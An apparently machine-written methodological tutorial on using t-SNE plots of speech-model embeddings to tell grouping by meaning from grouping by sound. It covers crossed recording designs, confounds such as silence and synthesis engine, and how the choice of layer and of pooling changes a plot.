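# Using t-SNE plots to tell whether a speech model separates inputs by meaning or by sound

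## What a plot of a speech model's embeddings is meant to show

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded speech as input. In voice assistants it is now often a language model with an audio front end, which lets it respond to recordings without a separate transcription program. The network turns each recording into a set of long lists of numbers, called embeddings. To see what these numbers capture, researchers often use t-SNE to reduce them to two dimensions and plot each recording as a dot. They then colour the dots by some property of the recordings and check whether the colours form separate groups. Grouping by what people said suggests that the model separates inputs by meaning, while grouping by voice, tone or room suggests that it separates them by sound.

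Suppose a voice assistant receives the words "Should we order the new pasta? No, let's just get the usual." One person may have said all of this, changing their mind halfway through, or one person may have asked the question and someone else answered it. The transcript is the same either way. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how voice assistants cope with interruptions, gives this example and reports that ordinary assistants tend to treat both versions as one speaker correcting themselves. To find out whether a model represents the difference, one could record a few hundred such exchanges in both versions, plot the embeddings, and see whether the one-voice and two-voice dots form separate groups.

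### From a recording to a single vector

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes most audio language models as a chain of three components. An audio encoder processes the sound, a projector converts the encoder's output into the language model's format, and the language model generates the answer.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model that Lee and colleagues later fine-tuned processes audio. The system first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second. It then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder turns this table into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for every 40 milliseconds of sound. The projector can be as simple as a single matrix, as in the related model Qwen2-Audio, where it maps vectors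 of 1,280 numbers to vectors of 4,096. The language model then processes the audio vectors and the vectors for any written prompt as one sequence.

The encoder and the language model are both stacks of layers. Each layer takes one vector for each position in the sequence, combines it with information from other positions, and outputs a new vector for that position. An embedding is the vector at one chosen layer and position, so a single recording has many. Koduru and colleagues count 33 layers in the language model of Qwen2-Audio. At one vector per 40 milliseconds, ten seconds of speech fills 250 positions, which gives 8,250 embeddings in the language model alone.

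The amount of audio each vector covers varies between models. It is 80 milliseconds in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) and about 160 in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines three models, including SALMONN, in which each vector covers 340 milliseconds. That is long enough for three or four speech sounds, whereas 40 milliseconds is shorter than nearly any single speech sound.

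Some recent models have no encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond chunks and sends each through a light projection straight into the language model. The early layers seem to do the encoder's work instead. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the first 12 layers of Gemma represent a recording in nearly the same way whatever text or image accompanies it. Within those layers, the vectors matched plain acoustic features best at layer 3, speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9. They began to match the meaning of whole sentences more closely at layer 10. Plots of the same recordings from layers 3 and 20 of this model therefore show quite different things.

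A plot with one dot per recording needs one vector per recording. The usual solution is mean pooling, the average over all $T$ positions at a chosen layer:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The average keeps what is constant throughout the recording and blurs what happens at one moment, such as a change of speaker. If the first voice fills 60 per cent of the positions and the second voice the rest, the pooled vector is a 60:40 blend of the two, with no record of which came first or that the speaker changed. Koduru and colleagues acknowledge that pooling discards timing that may matter for a style such as laughing, although plenty of information about style survived it in their tests. The alternative is to pick one position. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) follow the audio with a prompt such as "The speaker's gender is" and read the vector at the last word, because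 the model must have determined the attribute by then for its next word to be right.

### Four things under two names

"Sound" and "meaning" between them cover at least four properties of a recording, which can vary separately:

| Property | What it covers | Two recordings that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic properties | Voice, number of speakers, tone, room, noise, synthesis engine | "Call my sister", from a man in a car and from a woman in an office |
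| Phonetic form | The sequence of speech sounds | "Tomato" with a British and with an American vowel |
| Word content | The transcript | "Turn off the light" and "Switch off the lamp" |
| Meaning | What the speaker conveys or asks for | "Nice work", in earnest and in sarcasm |

Meaning and sound can never be perfectly separated, so treating them as simple opposites can mislead. Different words nearly always sound different, and tone of voice makes "Nice work" sarcastic. The two versions of the pasta exchange use the same words but differ in an acoustic property, the number of voices. They also differ in meaning, since in one a speaker changes their mind, and in the other two people disagree. A plot that separated the two versions would show separation by both sound and meaning.

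People mistake phonetic form for meaning more easily than any other property. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) tested speech encoders trained on audio without transcripts. It compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that mean nearly the same, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every model and at every layer, the embeddings of similar-sounding words were closer together than those of synonyms, which were only somewhat closer than those of random pairs. A tight cluster of recordings in such a model may therefore reflect shared syllables more than a shared subject.

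That result may not hold for audio language models. The Qwen2.5-Omni report, in explaining a design choice, states that the vectors its language model passes on reflect similarity of meaning more than similarity of sound. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked up the written word nearest to each vector leaving the projector, and the results differed by model. In the two models whose encoders derive from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the vectors often lay near English words with a related meaning, even when the speech was in another language. For example, the French *mardi* (Tuesday) was nearest to "Sunday". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest words were more often fragments that sounded like the spoken word, such as "desider" for the Italian *desiderio*. Their method could account for at most about half of the words in a transcript, so these tendencies only partly describe what the vectors hold.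 They are still reason enough not to assume that embeddings are semantic just because the system includes a language model.

### The right cue depends on the task

Which of these properties a good model should separate depends on its task. A voice assistant at a restaurant table should represent one voice and two voices differently, even when the words are the same. A safety filter for spoken requests should give the same verdict on a request in any accent, and different verdicts on a harmful and a harmless request in the same voice. A detector of synthetic speech can ignore the words. Separation by sound is therefore desirable in the assistant but a problem in the filter.

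Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" when a model relies on a cue that gives the right answer in training but is not the one the task is about. For synthetic speech detection, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) describes a shortcut as an accidental cue in the dataset that separates real from fake audio, rather than a trace left by the synthesis itself.

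Such a model can score well because training rewards any cue that lowers the error. If one synthesis engine produced 95 per cent of the harmful spoken requests in a dataset and another produced 95 per cent of the harmless ones, a model that responds only to the engine gets 95 per cent right. It also gets 95 per cent right on held-out recordings, because these come from the same collection and have the same imbalance. Its score drops to 50 per cent, which is chance, only when each engine produces half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. *SEAM* (2026), which deals with telling scripted from spontaneous speech in interviews, lists microphones, room acoustics, loudness and long silences among the cues that can stand in for a label, and warns that ordinary held-out accuracy can stay high when a model relies on them.

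Removing a suspected cue directly tests whether a model relies on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on sound classifiers whose training data paired each target sound with an irrelevant companion sound. Without the companion, the classifiers missed more of the targets in four of the pairings, including bird with wind and car with male speech. The pairing of dog with clock showed no such effect. A model may or may not learn to rely on an accidental cue in its training data.

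A model can also use words as a shortcut. On a popular test that requires models to classify spoken commands by intent, speech encoders score over 99 per cent. Choi and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on only the counts of the words in each command, without audio, word order or word meanings, and it scored 100 per cent. A model could therefore score highly on that test by picking up which words were spoken but not what they mean. In the restaurant case, Lee and colleagues worry that a model may take phrases typical of interruptions as a sign of a second speaker, regardless of the voices.

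### Three claims that a plot may have to support

You cannot tell from a score alone which cue produced it, so researchers also plot the embeddings. t-SNE finds each point's near neighbours in the original space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It then scatters the points on a page and moves them until each has, as far as possible, the same near neighbours as before. The perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point. t-SNE does not use the labels, which are added as colours afterwards. If one-voice and two-voice recordings still end up in separate patches, it is natural to conclude that the model tells them apart.

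"Tells them apart" can mean three things. The weakest claim, presence, is that the distinction is somewhere in the vectors, so that some procedure could recover it. The second, organisation, is that the distinction is one of the main ways the vectors are organised, so that recordings alike in this respect tend to lie near each other. The third, use, is that the model uses the distinction to produce its output, which would be different if that aspect of the recording changed.

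The usual test for whether information is present in embeddings is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from them. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) trained such probes at every layer of Gemma 4 12B. At layer 6, a probe could pick the right speaker from a known set 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell to 1.6 per cent by layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at the last layer. Probes could still identify the speaker's recorded gender almost perfectly through the last layer. Whether information is present therefore depends on the layer, and a layer can retain a coarse property of the voice without retaining a finer one.

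Embeddings can encode a distinction without clustering by it. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) measured how tightly groups of similar-sounding words (such as handshake, handbrake and handbook) clustered in two speech encoders. The groups hardly clustered in the full 768-dimensional space, but they separated well after a projection that the researchers had fitted using the group labels. The information occupied only a few of the hundreds of directions, so it barely affected ordinary distances.

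Koduru and colleagues report something similar for Whisper. They compared the same sentences in different speaking styles using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same internal arrangement, and found values between 0.92 and 1.00 throughout the encoder. Yet a probe could identify the style from the last layer with about 83 per cent accuracy, where chance is 14 per cent. The case is a little weaker than it looks, because the alignment score first subtracts each set's average. If whispering shifted every sentence's vector by the same amount in the same direction, the score would stay at 1 even though the whispered recordings had moved to a separate region.

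The researchers also tested whether the models use the information about speaking style that they encode. In the encoders of all the models tested, probes recovered the style with 82 to 85 per cent accuracy at the best layer. But when the researchers asked three of the models to describe the speaker's tone, the answers matched the true style 54 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni, 23 per cent for Chroma and 20 per cent for Qwen2-Audio. In Qwen2-Audio, the style could still be recovered with 78 to 80 per cent accuracy from every layer of the language model, yet the model identified whispering in only about 1 per cent of cases. The format may explain some of this gap, since the probe chose among seven fixed labels while the models answered in their own words, which the researchers then sorted. But it can hardly explain why Chroma answered "angry" for "Go to hell!" in all seven styles, including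 laughing and whispering.

Yang and colleagues found another way the same failure can happen. When their models misidentified an attribute such as emotion, the correct answer could often be recovered from intermediate layers but became harder to recover from deeper ones.

A model can also use information that does not visibly organise its embeddings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that many analyses favour whatever accounts for most of the variation among the vectors, while important signals may lie in components that vary little. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that such features can be hard to detect for anyone who does not already know what to look for. Organisation implies presence, and use implies presence somewhere in the network, though not necessarily at the layer and position plotted. Neither organisation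 nor use implies the other. Lee and colleagues take the separate clusters in their own t-SNE plot as a sign of "genuine acoustic discrimination". If that phrase describes how their assistant decides on its replies, it is a claim about use and needs evidence from the replies.

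## Choosing recordings in which meaning and sound come apart

A reader can use a plot to distinguish two properties only if they vary independently in the recordings. Suppose Anna records every request to turn off a light, Ben records every request for music, and the embeddings form two separate clusters. The model may have grouped the recordings by request or by voice. Changing the t-SNE settings will not show which, because colouring the points by request would divide them in the same way as colouring them by speaker.

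A little algebra shows how much this matters when the match is only partial. Give each recording a meaning $m$ and a sound $s$, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that each shifts the pooled embedding by a fixed vector:

$$\bar{h} = c + m\,a + s\,b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the shift due to meaning, $b$ is the shift due to sound, $c$ is a common starting point and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Let $p_1$ be the share of recordings with sound 1 among those with meaning 1, and $p_0$ the same share among those with meaning 0. If everything else averages out, the difference between the two meaning groups' average embeddings is

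$$\Delta = a + (p_1 - p_0)\,b$$

For Anna and Ben the shares are 1 and 0, so the difference is $a + b$, and the data can't show how much comes from each term. Equal shares remove the second term, but nearly equal shares may not be enough. If a change of voice moves an embedding ten times as far as a change of request, a split of 55 to 45 per cent contributes as much to the difference as the request does. In real embeddings the two shifts don't always simply add up, because a sarcastic tone, for example, changes what the words mean.

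### The crossed design

The solution is to record every combination of the properties. For words and one acoustic property, here the voice, this gives four kinds of pairs:

| | Same voice | Different voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Same words** | Anna says "Turn off the light" twice | Anna and Ben both say "Turn off the light" |
| **Different words** | Anna says "Turn off the light" and "Play some jazz" | Anna says "Turn off the light", Ben says "Play some jazz" |

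The top-left pair shows how far apart two embeddings are when nothing of interest has changed. The top-right pair adds the effect of the voice, and the bottom-left pair adds the effect of the words. The collection we started with has only top-left and bottom-right pairs, so we can't use it to separate the two effects. The pasta exchange belongs in the top-right cell, with the number of voices as the acoustic property. Lee and colleagues build same-transcript pairs of this kind.

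The recordings in this table can show whether a model groups inputs by sound or by words, but not whether it groups them by words or by meaning. To test that, you also need paraphrases, such as "Turn off the light" and "Switch off the lamp", and pairs that share nearly all their words but mean different things, such as "Turn off the light" and "Turn on the light". If the first pair lies closer together than the second when all the sentences are spoken in the same voice, the model is grouping inputs by more than shared words.

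Suppose ten people each record the same 20 requests in three phrasings, which makes 600 clips. A model that groups strictly by voice should produce ten patches of 60 dots. Grouping by wording should produce 60 patches of ten, and grouping by meaning should produce 20 patches of 30. These outcomes look different, though a real plot may well mix them, with small patches for voices inside larger ones for requests.

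Paraphrases need checking too, because they often share sounds. Choi and colleagues measured this by counting how many speech sounds must change to turn one word into another, then dividing by the length of the longer word. They treated words as sounding alike if the result was 0.4 or less. Only 0.1 per cent of random pairs scored that low, and "bread" and "braids" just qualify. They also compared their pairs with random pairs and with repetitions of the same word. These comparisons are useful because all the embeddings in some models lie close together, so even two unrelated words can have a similarity that looks high.

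For whole sentences, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses recordings of 638 sentence pairs from a standard test of similarity in meaning. It compares each pair in 16 combinations of speakers and averages the results, so the score doesn't depend on a single voice.

Tone of voice can also be crossed with meaning. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) combines five vocal emotions with positive, neutral and negative sentences. A speech synthesiser that copies the tone of a reference recording produced 77,559 clips covering all 15 combinations, such as an angry voice saying "I appreciate that".

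The researchers then checked whether the clips conveyed the intended words and emotions. Automatic transcripts had a word error rate of about 10 per cent. Three listeners judged the emotion in 150 clips, and their majority verdict matched the intended one 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Listeners made similar mistakes with the original actors, so the synthesiser is probably not the main problem. But if a plot of these clips were coloured by intended emotion, roughly a third of the dots would have a colour that listeners would not have given them, so overlapping colours could come from the labels as easily as from the model.

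Chen and colleagues also removed clips whose emotion an automatic recogniser judged to be clearly wrong. The recogniser was built on Whisper, as were the audio encoders of the models they later tested. The filter may therefore have favoured clips whose emotion such encoders detect easily, which would make the groups look better separated than they otherwise would.

### Holding a property constant or balancing it

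You can control for an unwanted property by keeping it the same in every clip or by varying it equally in every group. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, which studied how Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal respond to spoken requests, including harmful ones. They used synthetic speech because natural collections mix differences in speaker, accent, emotion and recording conditions.

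For the safety test, the researchers used a synthesiser to read 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, in a single neutral female voice with an American accent. They also normalised the loudness and limited the duration. If a model refuses more requests about fraud than about cruelty to animals, the voice cannot be the reason. For the fairness test, they used 350 harmless and 350 harmful prompts, each in 48 versions that varied in gender, accent and emotion, for a total of 33,600 recordings.

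Because the safety recordings use a single voice, the results hold only for that voice, and a plot of them could not show whether accent matters. A plot of the fairness recordings could, but accent might dominate the layout and hide a weaker grouping by request. It therefore makes sense to hold constant the factors you are not studying and balance the recordings across those your conclusion should cover.

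Aloufi and colleagues scored a response for safety only if it passed a check that the model had understood the request. Another language model judged whether each response was relevant to the question, and a refusal could count as understanding. Among the responses that passed, Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50 per cent of the harmful requests and Qwen2-Audio about 46 per cent. On a sample, a human annotator agreed with 96 per cent of the judgements about comprehension but only 68 per cent of those about safety.

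It is also worth checking whether the model hears the clips correctly before plotting them. If it mishears half the clips in a group, the group may scatter even though the model handles the meaning of clear speech well. But dropping misheard clips one at a time can unbalance the voices and requests in the set. If the model mishears more of Ben's clips than Anna's, more of the remaining clips will be Anna's, and some requests may lose more clips than others. It is safer to drop a sentence in every voice or keep all its clips.

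The harmless prompts in the fairness test come from a collection for spoken question answering, and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark. Even with the voice controlled, a plot of the two could therefore separate by topic or phrasing instead of harm. This matters less for the comparisons Aloufi and colleagues make, which mostly concern the same prompt in different voices.

### Common confounds

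Some properties cause trouble so often that it is worth planning for them before recording anything.

| Confound | How it can stand in for meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis engine | One engine voices most clips in a group | Have every engine voice every sentence |
| Natural or synthetic speech | People record one group and a synthesiser voices the other | Use one kind throughout, or both kinds for every sentence |
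| Duration | The sentences in one group are longer | Match sentences for length and trim the silence at both ends |
| Loudness | The groups come from different microphones or settings | Scale every clip to the same level, measured over the speech only |
| Pauses, overlaps and joins | Only one group consists of clips spliced together | Splice the other group too, with pauses of the same length |
| Sentence templates | Most sentences in one group begin "How do I" | Use the same range of sentence forms in both groups |

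Even silence can produce the first two confounds. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) examined ASVspoof, a series of public datasets for detecting synthetic speech, and found that the length of the silence around the speech was a strong hint as to whether a clip was natural. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* compared eleven acoustic measurements across several editions of these datasets. In the 2019 edition, measures of silence were among those that best separated natural from synthetic speech. Their usefulness depended heavily on the synthesis engine, and for several engines the silence at the start was nearly enough on its own. In the later ASVspoof 5, the organisers had trimmed the silences and evened out the energy of the evaluation clips, and the difference almost disappeared.

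The ASVspoof 5 training clips had not had this treatment. When the researchers added them to the 2019 training data, the difference in silence between the groups grew. A larger collection is therefore no safer if the new clips have the same bias. The worked example of harmful and harmless requests also involves an artefact of synthetic speech.

Before computing any embeddings, you can measure the duration, level and silences of every clip and draw a histogram of each property for each group. If the histograms for a property hardly overlap, you won't be able to use the t-SNE plot to rule out that property as the cause of any separation between the groups.

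Duration is easy to change, but harder to change without introducing another confound. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a study of how to rate the severity of speech disorders, tests duration, noise and speech rate as possible shortcuts, and points out that adding silence is enough to change duration. But if you pad two seconds of speech to four with silence before making a plot, half the vectors in the pooled average come from the padding. Speeding up the speech changes its rate instead. Choosing sentences of similar length avoids both problems.

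The table recommends measuring only the speech when scaling loudness, because silence lowers a clip's average level. If half of a clip is silent, its average level is about 3 decibels lower than that of its speech alone, so scaling whole clips to the same level would make its speech about 3 decibels louder than the speech in a clip without pauses.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained a classifier to recognise dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control, in recordings of 15 speakers. The classifier relied most on measurements of loudness, which can depend on how close the microphone was. After they scaled the recordings to the same level, it relied mostly on variation in the resonances and spectral shape of the voice. It scored 0.83 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.82 for full recordings before scaling, so it apparently did not need the loudness cue.

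Joins between recordings matter most when one group of clips has two speakers and the other has one. If you splice recordings together to make the two-speaker clips but leave the one-speaker clips whole, a model can separate the groups by the splice. *Waveform Boundary Detection for Partially Spoofed Audio* (2022) describes a network that does almost exactly this by estimating how likely each short stretch of audio is to contain a join. Cutting the one-speaker clips at the same place and rejoining them gives both groups a join. Overlapping speech can't be matched this way, because one person cannot talk over themselves. Clips with overlap should go in a separate group so that its effect on the plot isn't mistaken for the effect of a second speaker.

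Templated phrasing is the confound most likely to be mistaken for meaning. Fluent Speech Commands, a popular intent test, has 30,000 recordings but only 31 intents. Choi and colleagues scored 100 per cent on it using word counts. They got the same score on a version with new speakers, so new voices do not solve the problem. A stricter version also keeps the phrases in the test recordings as different as possible from those in training.

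Researchers still use this dataset as evidence of understanding. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict the dataset's intents from every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Accuracy rose sharply at layer 7 and fell after layer 14, and the paper calls the layers in between the "semantic understanding layers". The paper offers two other analyses in support, but the rise in accuracy could equally mark where the words become readable from the model's activations.

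Sentences written by language models tend to make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues decided against generated sentences because these often repeat the same structures and words when you need more than a hundred. They took sentences from Reddit instead and used a language model only to filter them. Choi and colleagues' method is a quick test for sentences from any source. It trains a simple classifier on the word counts of the transcripts. If the classifier can predict the meaning labels of sentences it has not seen, a plot that separates those labels may be showing differences in vocabulary.

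You can also test for confounds you have not thought of by cutting the speech out of the recordings and classifying what is left. Jouaiti and Ma did this with five clinical datasets. With embeddings from the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0, the near-silent remainder scored 0.90 for dysarthria, against 0.87 for the full recordings. In a collection of people who stutter, classifying the recording site scored 0.89 without the speech and 0.85 with it. In one set of smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, however, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.46 without the speech. The exact scores mean little because some of these datasets are small, and dividing 15 speakers into training and test groups leaves only about three for the test. Even so, scores for near-silence should not come close to those for the full recordings.

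You can do the equivalent for a plot by embedding the silent parts of your clips and checking whether the same groups appear. If they do, noise reduction doesn't reliably fix the problem. After Jouaiti and Ma applied it to the full recordings, the classifier still identified the recording site with a score of 0.85.

### Colouring the same plot by every variable

Even with a careful design, it helps to colour the finished plot by every variable you know of, including the ones you hoped to eliminate. In the example with 600 clips, that means request, phrasing and voice, then duration, loudness, synthesis engine and recording session. A colour gradient suits quantities such as duration. The colourings are easier to compare if they all use the same t-SNE run, because a new run can arrange the dots differently.

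If the patches match the requests and every other colouring looks mixed, the obvious alternative explanations become less likely. If the patches match both the request and the recording session, you can't tell from the plot which of the two is responsible, and you need new recordings. You can't check a variable that nobody noted down, so it helps to note details such as the microphone and the date from the start.

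In *SpidR*, for example, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the embeddings of the SpidR speech encoder, which was trained without transcripts, reflect speech sounds more than speakers. They took ten examples of every phone, or individual speech sound, from each speaker in a set of audiobook recordings, which gave about 15,000 embeddings. Since every speaker contributed every phone, phone and speaker varied independently. The researchers coloured the same t-SNE plot first by class of phone and then by the speaker's gender. The phone classes formed clear clusters, while the genders were mixed.

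They concluded that speaker information "is not directly extractable from the embeddings", which is a stronger claim than the plot supports. A probe might still detect gender where the colours are mixed, and voices differ in other ways too. The researchers' own measurements suggest that the voice still has some effect. On the harder recordings, a speech sound lay closer to a different sound than to another example of itself 3.74 per cent of the time when all the examples came from one speaker, and 4.95 per cent when they came from two. The plot is good evidence that SpidR organises its embeddings by phonetic form, but it cannot show whether the model separates inputs by meaning, because single phones have no meaning.

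In *Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations*, Grundhuber, Halimeh and Habets (2025) trained a neural codec, a network that compresses audio and then reconstructs it, to store speech in one half of its embedding and the acoustics of the room in the other. They added the simulated echo of different rooms to recordings without echo, so every recording could be combined with every room.

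One set contained 100 excerpts in 10 rooms, each from a different speaker according to the caption. The researchers coloured it by room. The rooms formed distinct clusters in the plot of the acoustic half and overlapped in the plot of the speech half. The other set contained 10 speakers in 100 rooms and was coloured by speaker. The speakers formed distinct clusters in the plot of the speech half and overlapped more in the plot of the acoustic half. The text and the caption are inconsistent about which panels belong to which set, so readers have to match them using the plots.

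This is good evidence that the two halves hold different things, but weaker evidence about what the speech half holds. Each of the 10 speakers contributed only one utterance, so each cluster consists of the same recording in 100 rooms. The dots in a cluster share a voice, but also words, rhythm and pitch. The researchers call this clustering by speaker, but clustering by sentence would look the same. If ten speakers had read the same ten sentences in ten rooms, the researchers would still have had 1,000 dots and could have coloured them by speaker, sentence and room. They also chose diverse rooms, with echoes that took between 0.04 and 2 seconds to die away, and more similar rooms might not separate as well.

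The third example has only one colouring. *WavCube* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact embedding for understanding and generating speech. To show that the embedding captures meaning, the paper plots ten classes of environmental sound. The classes formed compact, separate groups in WavCube, much as they did in WavLM, the speech encoder it derives from, but overlapped heavily in plots of spectrograms and of embeddings trained to reconstruct audio. The paper calls this "semantic separability".

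It is hard to separate meaning from sound with such classes, because a recording belongs to the barking-dog class if it sounds like a barking dog, and barking differs from rain in pitch, rhythm and nearly every other measurable property. The best argument for the researchers' reading is that the classes overlap in the spectrogram plot, which suggests that plain acoustic features are not enough to separate them. But the researchers averaged each spectrogram over time, which removes the rhythm that distinguishes a series of barks from steady rain. An embedding that captured such patterns could separate the classes without representing what a dog is.

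A better test with environmental sounds would use different sources that sound alike, such as rain and frying food, and sources of the same kind that sound different, such as small and large dogs. This would still test recognition of sound sources, whereas WavCube is meant for speech. In a separate speech test, a classifier trained on WavCube embeddings identified the intent of spoken commands with 90 per cent accuracy. The commands came from Fluent Speech Commands, so that score may reflect vocabulary rather than meaning.

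## Choosing the layer and the vector to plot

Two plots from the same model could group the same 600 recordings of spoken requests differently, one by voice and the other by request. Before running t-SNE, you have to choose a component of the model and a layer, reduce each recording's sequence of vectors to a single vector, and decide how to measure distance. Each choice can make sound or meaning easier to see in the plot.

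### Encoder, projector or language model

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, measured how the balance between voice and words changes along the chain. They connected several audio encoders to the same language model and compared two kinds of pairs from the crossed design:

$$r = \frac{\bar d(\text{same words, different speakers})}{\bar d(\text{same speaker, different words})}$$

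Here $\bar d$ is the average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If $r$ is below 1, changing the words moves an embedding further than changing the speaker.

With Whisper-Small, an encoder trained to transcribe speech, the ratio was 0.84 at the encoder's output and 0.90 at the language model's output. With DAC-VAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct the waveform, it fell from 0.98 to 0.88 between the same two points. The difference between the encoders is much smaller by the end of the language model. All these values are fairly close to 1, so the vectors group only slightly more by words than by speaker. The recordings came from one man and one woman in a single session of an acted dialogue collection, and two more similar voices would probably give lower ratios.

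The projector can rearrange embeddings without losing much information. In Qwen2-Audio it multiplies each encoder vector by a matrix $W$, so the squared distance between two recordings changes from $\|x-y\|^2$ to $\|W(x-y)\|^2$. This stretches some directions and shrinks others. A linear probe can compensate by changing its weights, but t-SNE can't, because it works from the distances. Koduru and colleagues found that the similarity in arrangement between speaking styles dropped from about 0.95 to 0.60 at this projector, while a probe could still identify the style with about 79 per cent accuracy. Plots made before and after the projector could therefore look quite different, even though a probe can recover the style almost equally well from both.

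The claim being tested should determine which layer and vector to plot. The encoder's output can show whether the encoder picks up a second voice. For a claim about the assistant's reply, a late layer of the language model is more relevant.

### Early, middle or late layers

Rahul and colleagues' probes recovered pitch best at layer 4 of Gemma 4 12B, loudness at layer 5 and individual speech sounds at layer 11. The speech-sound probe's score fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.13 at layer 24. Acoustic properties are easiest to recover from early layers and phonetic form from middle layers, as Harwath and colleagues also found in the same model. The exact peak matters less than the region around it, since the speaker-identity probe stayed within 5 per cent of its best score from layer 3 to layer 8. A pattern that appears at layer 6 but not at layers 5 or 7 is somewhat suspect.

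In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) show how much a plot can change between layers. They studied the base version of the speech encoder WavLM using ASVspoof 5, a dataset of real and fake speech. For each clip and layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation over time of each of the 768 numbers in the layer's output, which gave a vector of 1,536 numbers. They then plotted these vectors for the evaluation recordings, which include fake speech produced by 16 methods.

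At layer 1, the methods overlapped. At layer 6, they formed distinct clusters, apparently separate from real speech. At layer 11, they formed a continuous horseshoe, with real speech at one end. The researchers saw the same pattern with several random seeds, though they don't say how many, and with perplexities of 20, 30 and 50.

An arc suggests a gradient. If a single quantity, such as how natural the voice sounds, largely determined each clip's embedding, a clip's nearest neighbours would sound slightly more or slightly less natural, and those clips would have neighbours further along in each direction. A layout that keeps neighbours together would draw this chain as a strip, which can bend into an arc. Distinct categories would leave gaps, because few clips in one category would have near neighbours in another.

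To find out what the gradient might be, Mallat and colleagues measured how closely each layer's embeddings matched 17 acoustic features. They compressed the embeddings to 50 dimensions and used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of two sets of numbers that vary together as closely as possible. Three measures of voice quality matched the embeddings more closely with depth:

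| Measure | What it describes | Layer 0 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Irregular timing of the vocal folds' vibrations | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Shimmer | Irregular strength of those vibrations | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | How much of the voice is tone and not noise | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Most other features peaked around layer 7 and then declined. The spectral centroid, a rough measure of a sound's brightness, reached 0.96 there. The researchers conclude that late layers arrange fake speech along "a gradient of vocal naturalness". Layer 11 was also best at telling real speech from fake, with an equal error rate (the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally common) of 6.07 per cent on the evaluation recordings.

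The gradient is plausible, but the evidence that it consists of voice quality is indirect. The correlations come from the training and development recordings, which contain different synthesis methods from those in the plots. They also describe each layer as a whole, not positions along the arc. A simple test would be to colour the layer 11 plot by jitter. If the gradient is one of voice quality, the colour should change steadily from one end of the arc to the other. The correlations also don't explain why layer 6 has discrete clusters, since brightness varies as continuously as jitter does. Seven of the 16 methods alter fake speech already produced by another system, so some of the continuity may come from how the dataset was built.

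The curve itself adds little evidence of a gradient. The researchers cite a 2008 paper by Diaconis, Goel and Holmes for the link between horseshoes and gradients, but that paper analyses multidimensional scaling and related methods, not t-SNE. A curve in a t-SNE plot can also come from the starting layout, which the researchers don't specify. If every run started from the same layout, changing the seed would have been a weak test.

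### One position or an average over time

How much of an event survives averaging over time depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a restaurant exchange lasts ten seconds, and the second person says only "No" in the last 0.4 seconds. At one vector per 40 milliseconds, 10 of the 250 vectors cover the second voice. Let one number in each vector be 0 for the first voice and 10 for the second. In the version where one person says everything, it is 0 throughout. The two-voice version gives these values:

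| Summary of the clip | Value with two voices |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole clip | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation over the whole clip | 1.96 |
| Average over the last second | 4 |
| Maximum | 10 |
| Last position | 10 |

Suppose that two exchanges with different words lie 2 units apart in the other dimensions. With the whole-clip average, the two versions of one exchange are only 0.4 apart, so each dot's nearest neighbour is the other version of the same exchange. A different exchange is 2 units away if it has the same number of voices and 2.04 if it doesn't, so the two colours will mix almost at random. Averaging the same model's vectors over only the last second changes those distances between different exchanges to 2 and 4.47, and the plot should split into one-voice and two-voice groups.

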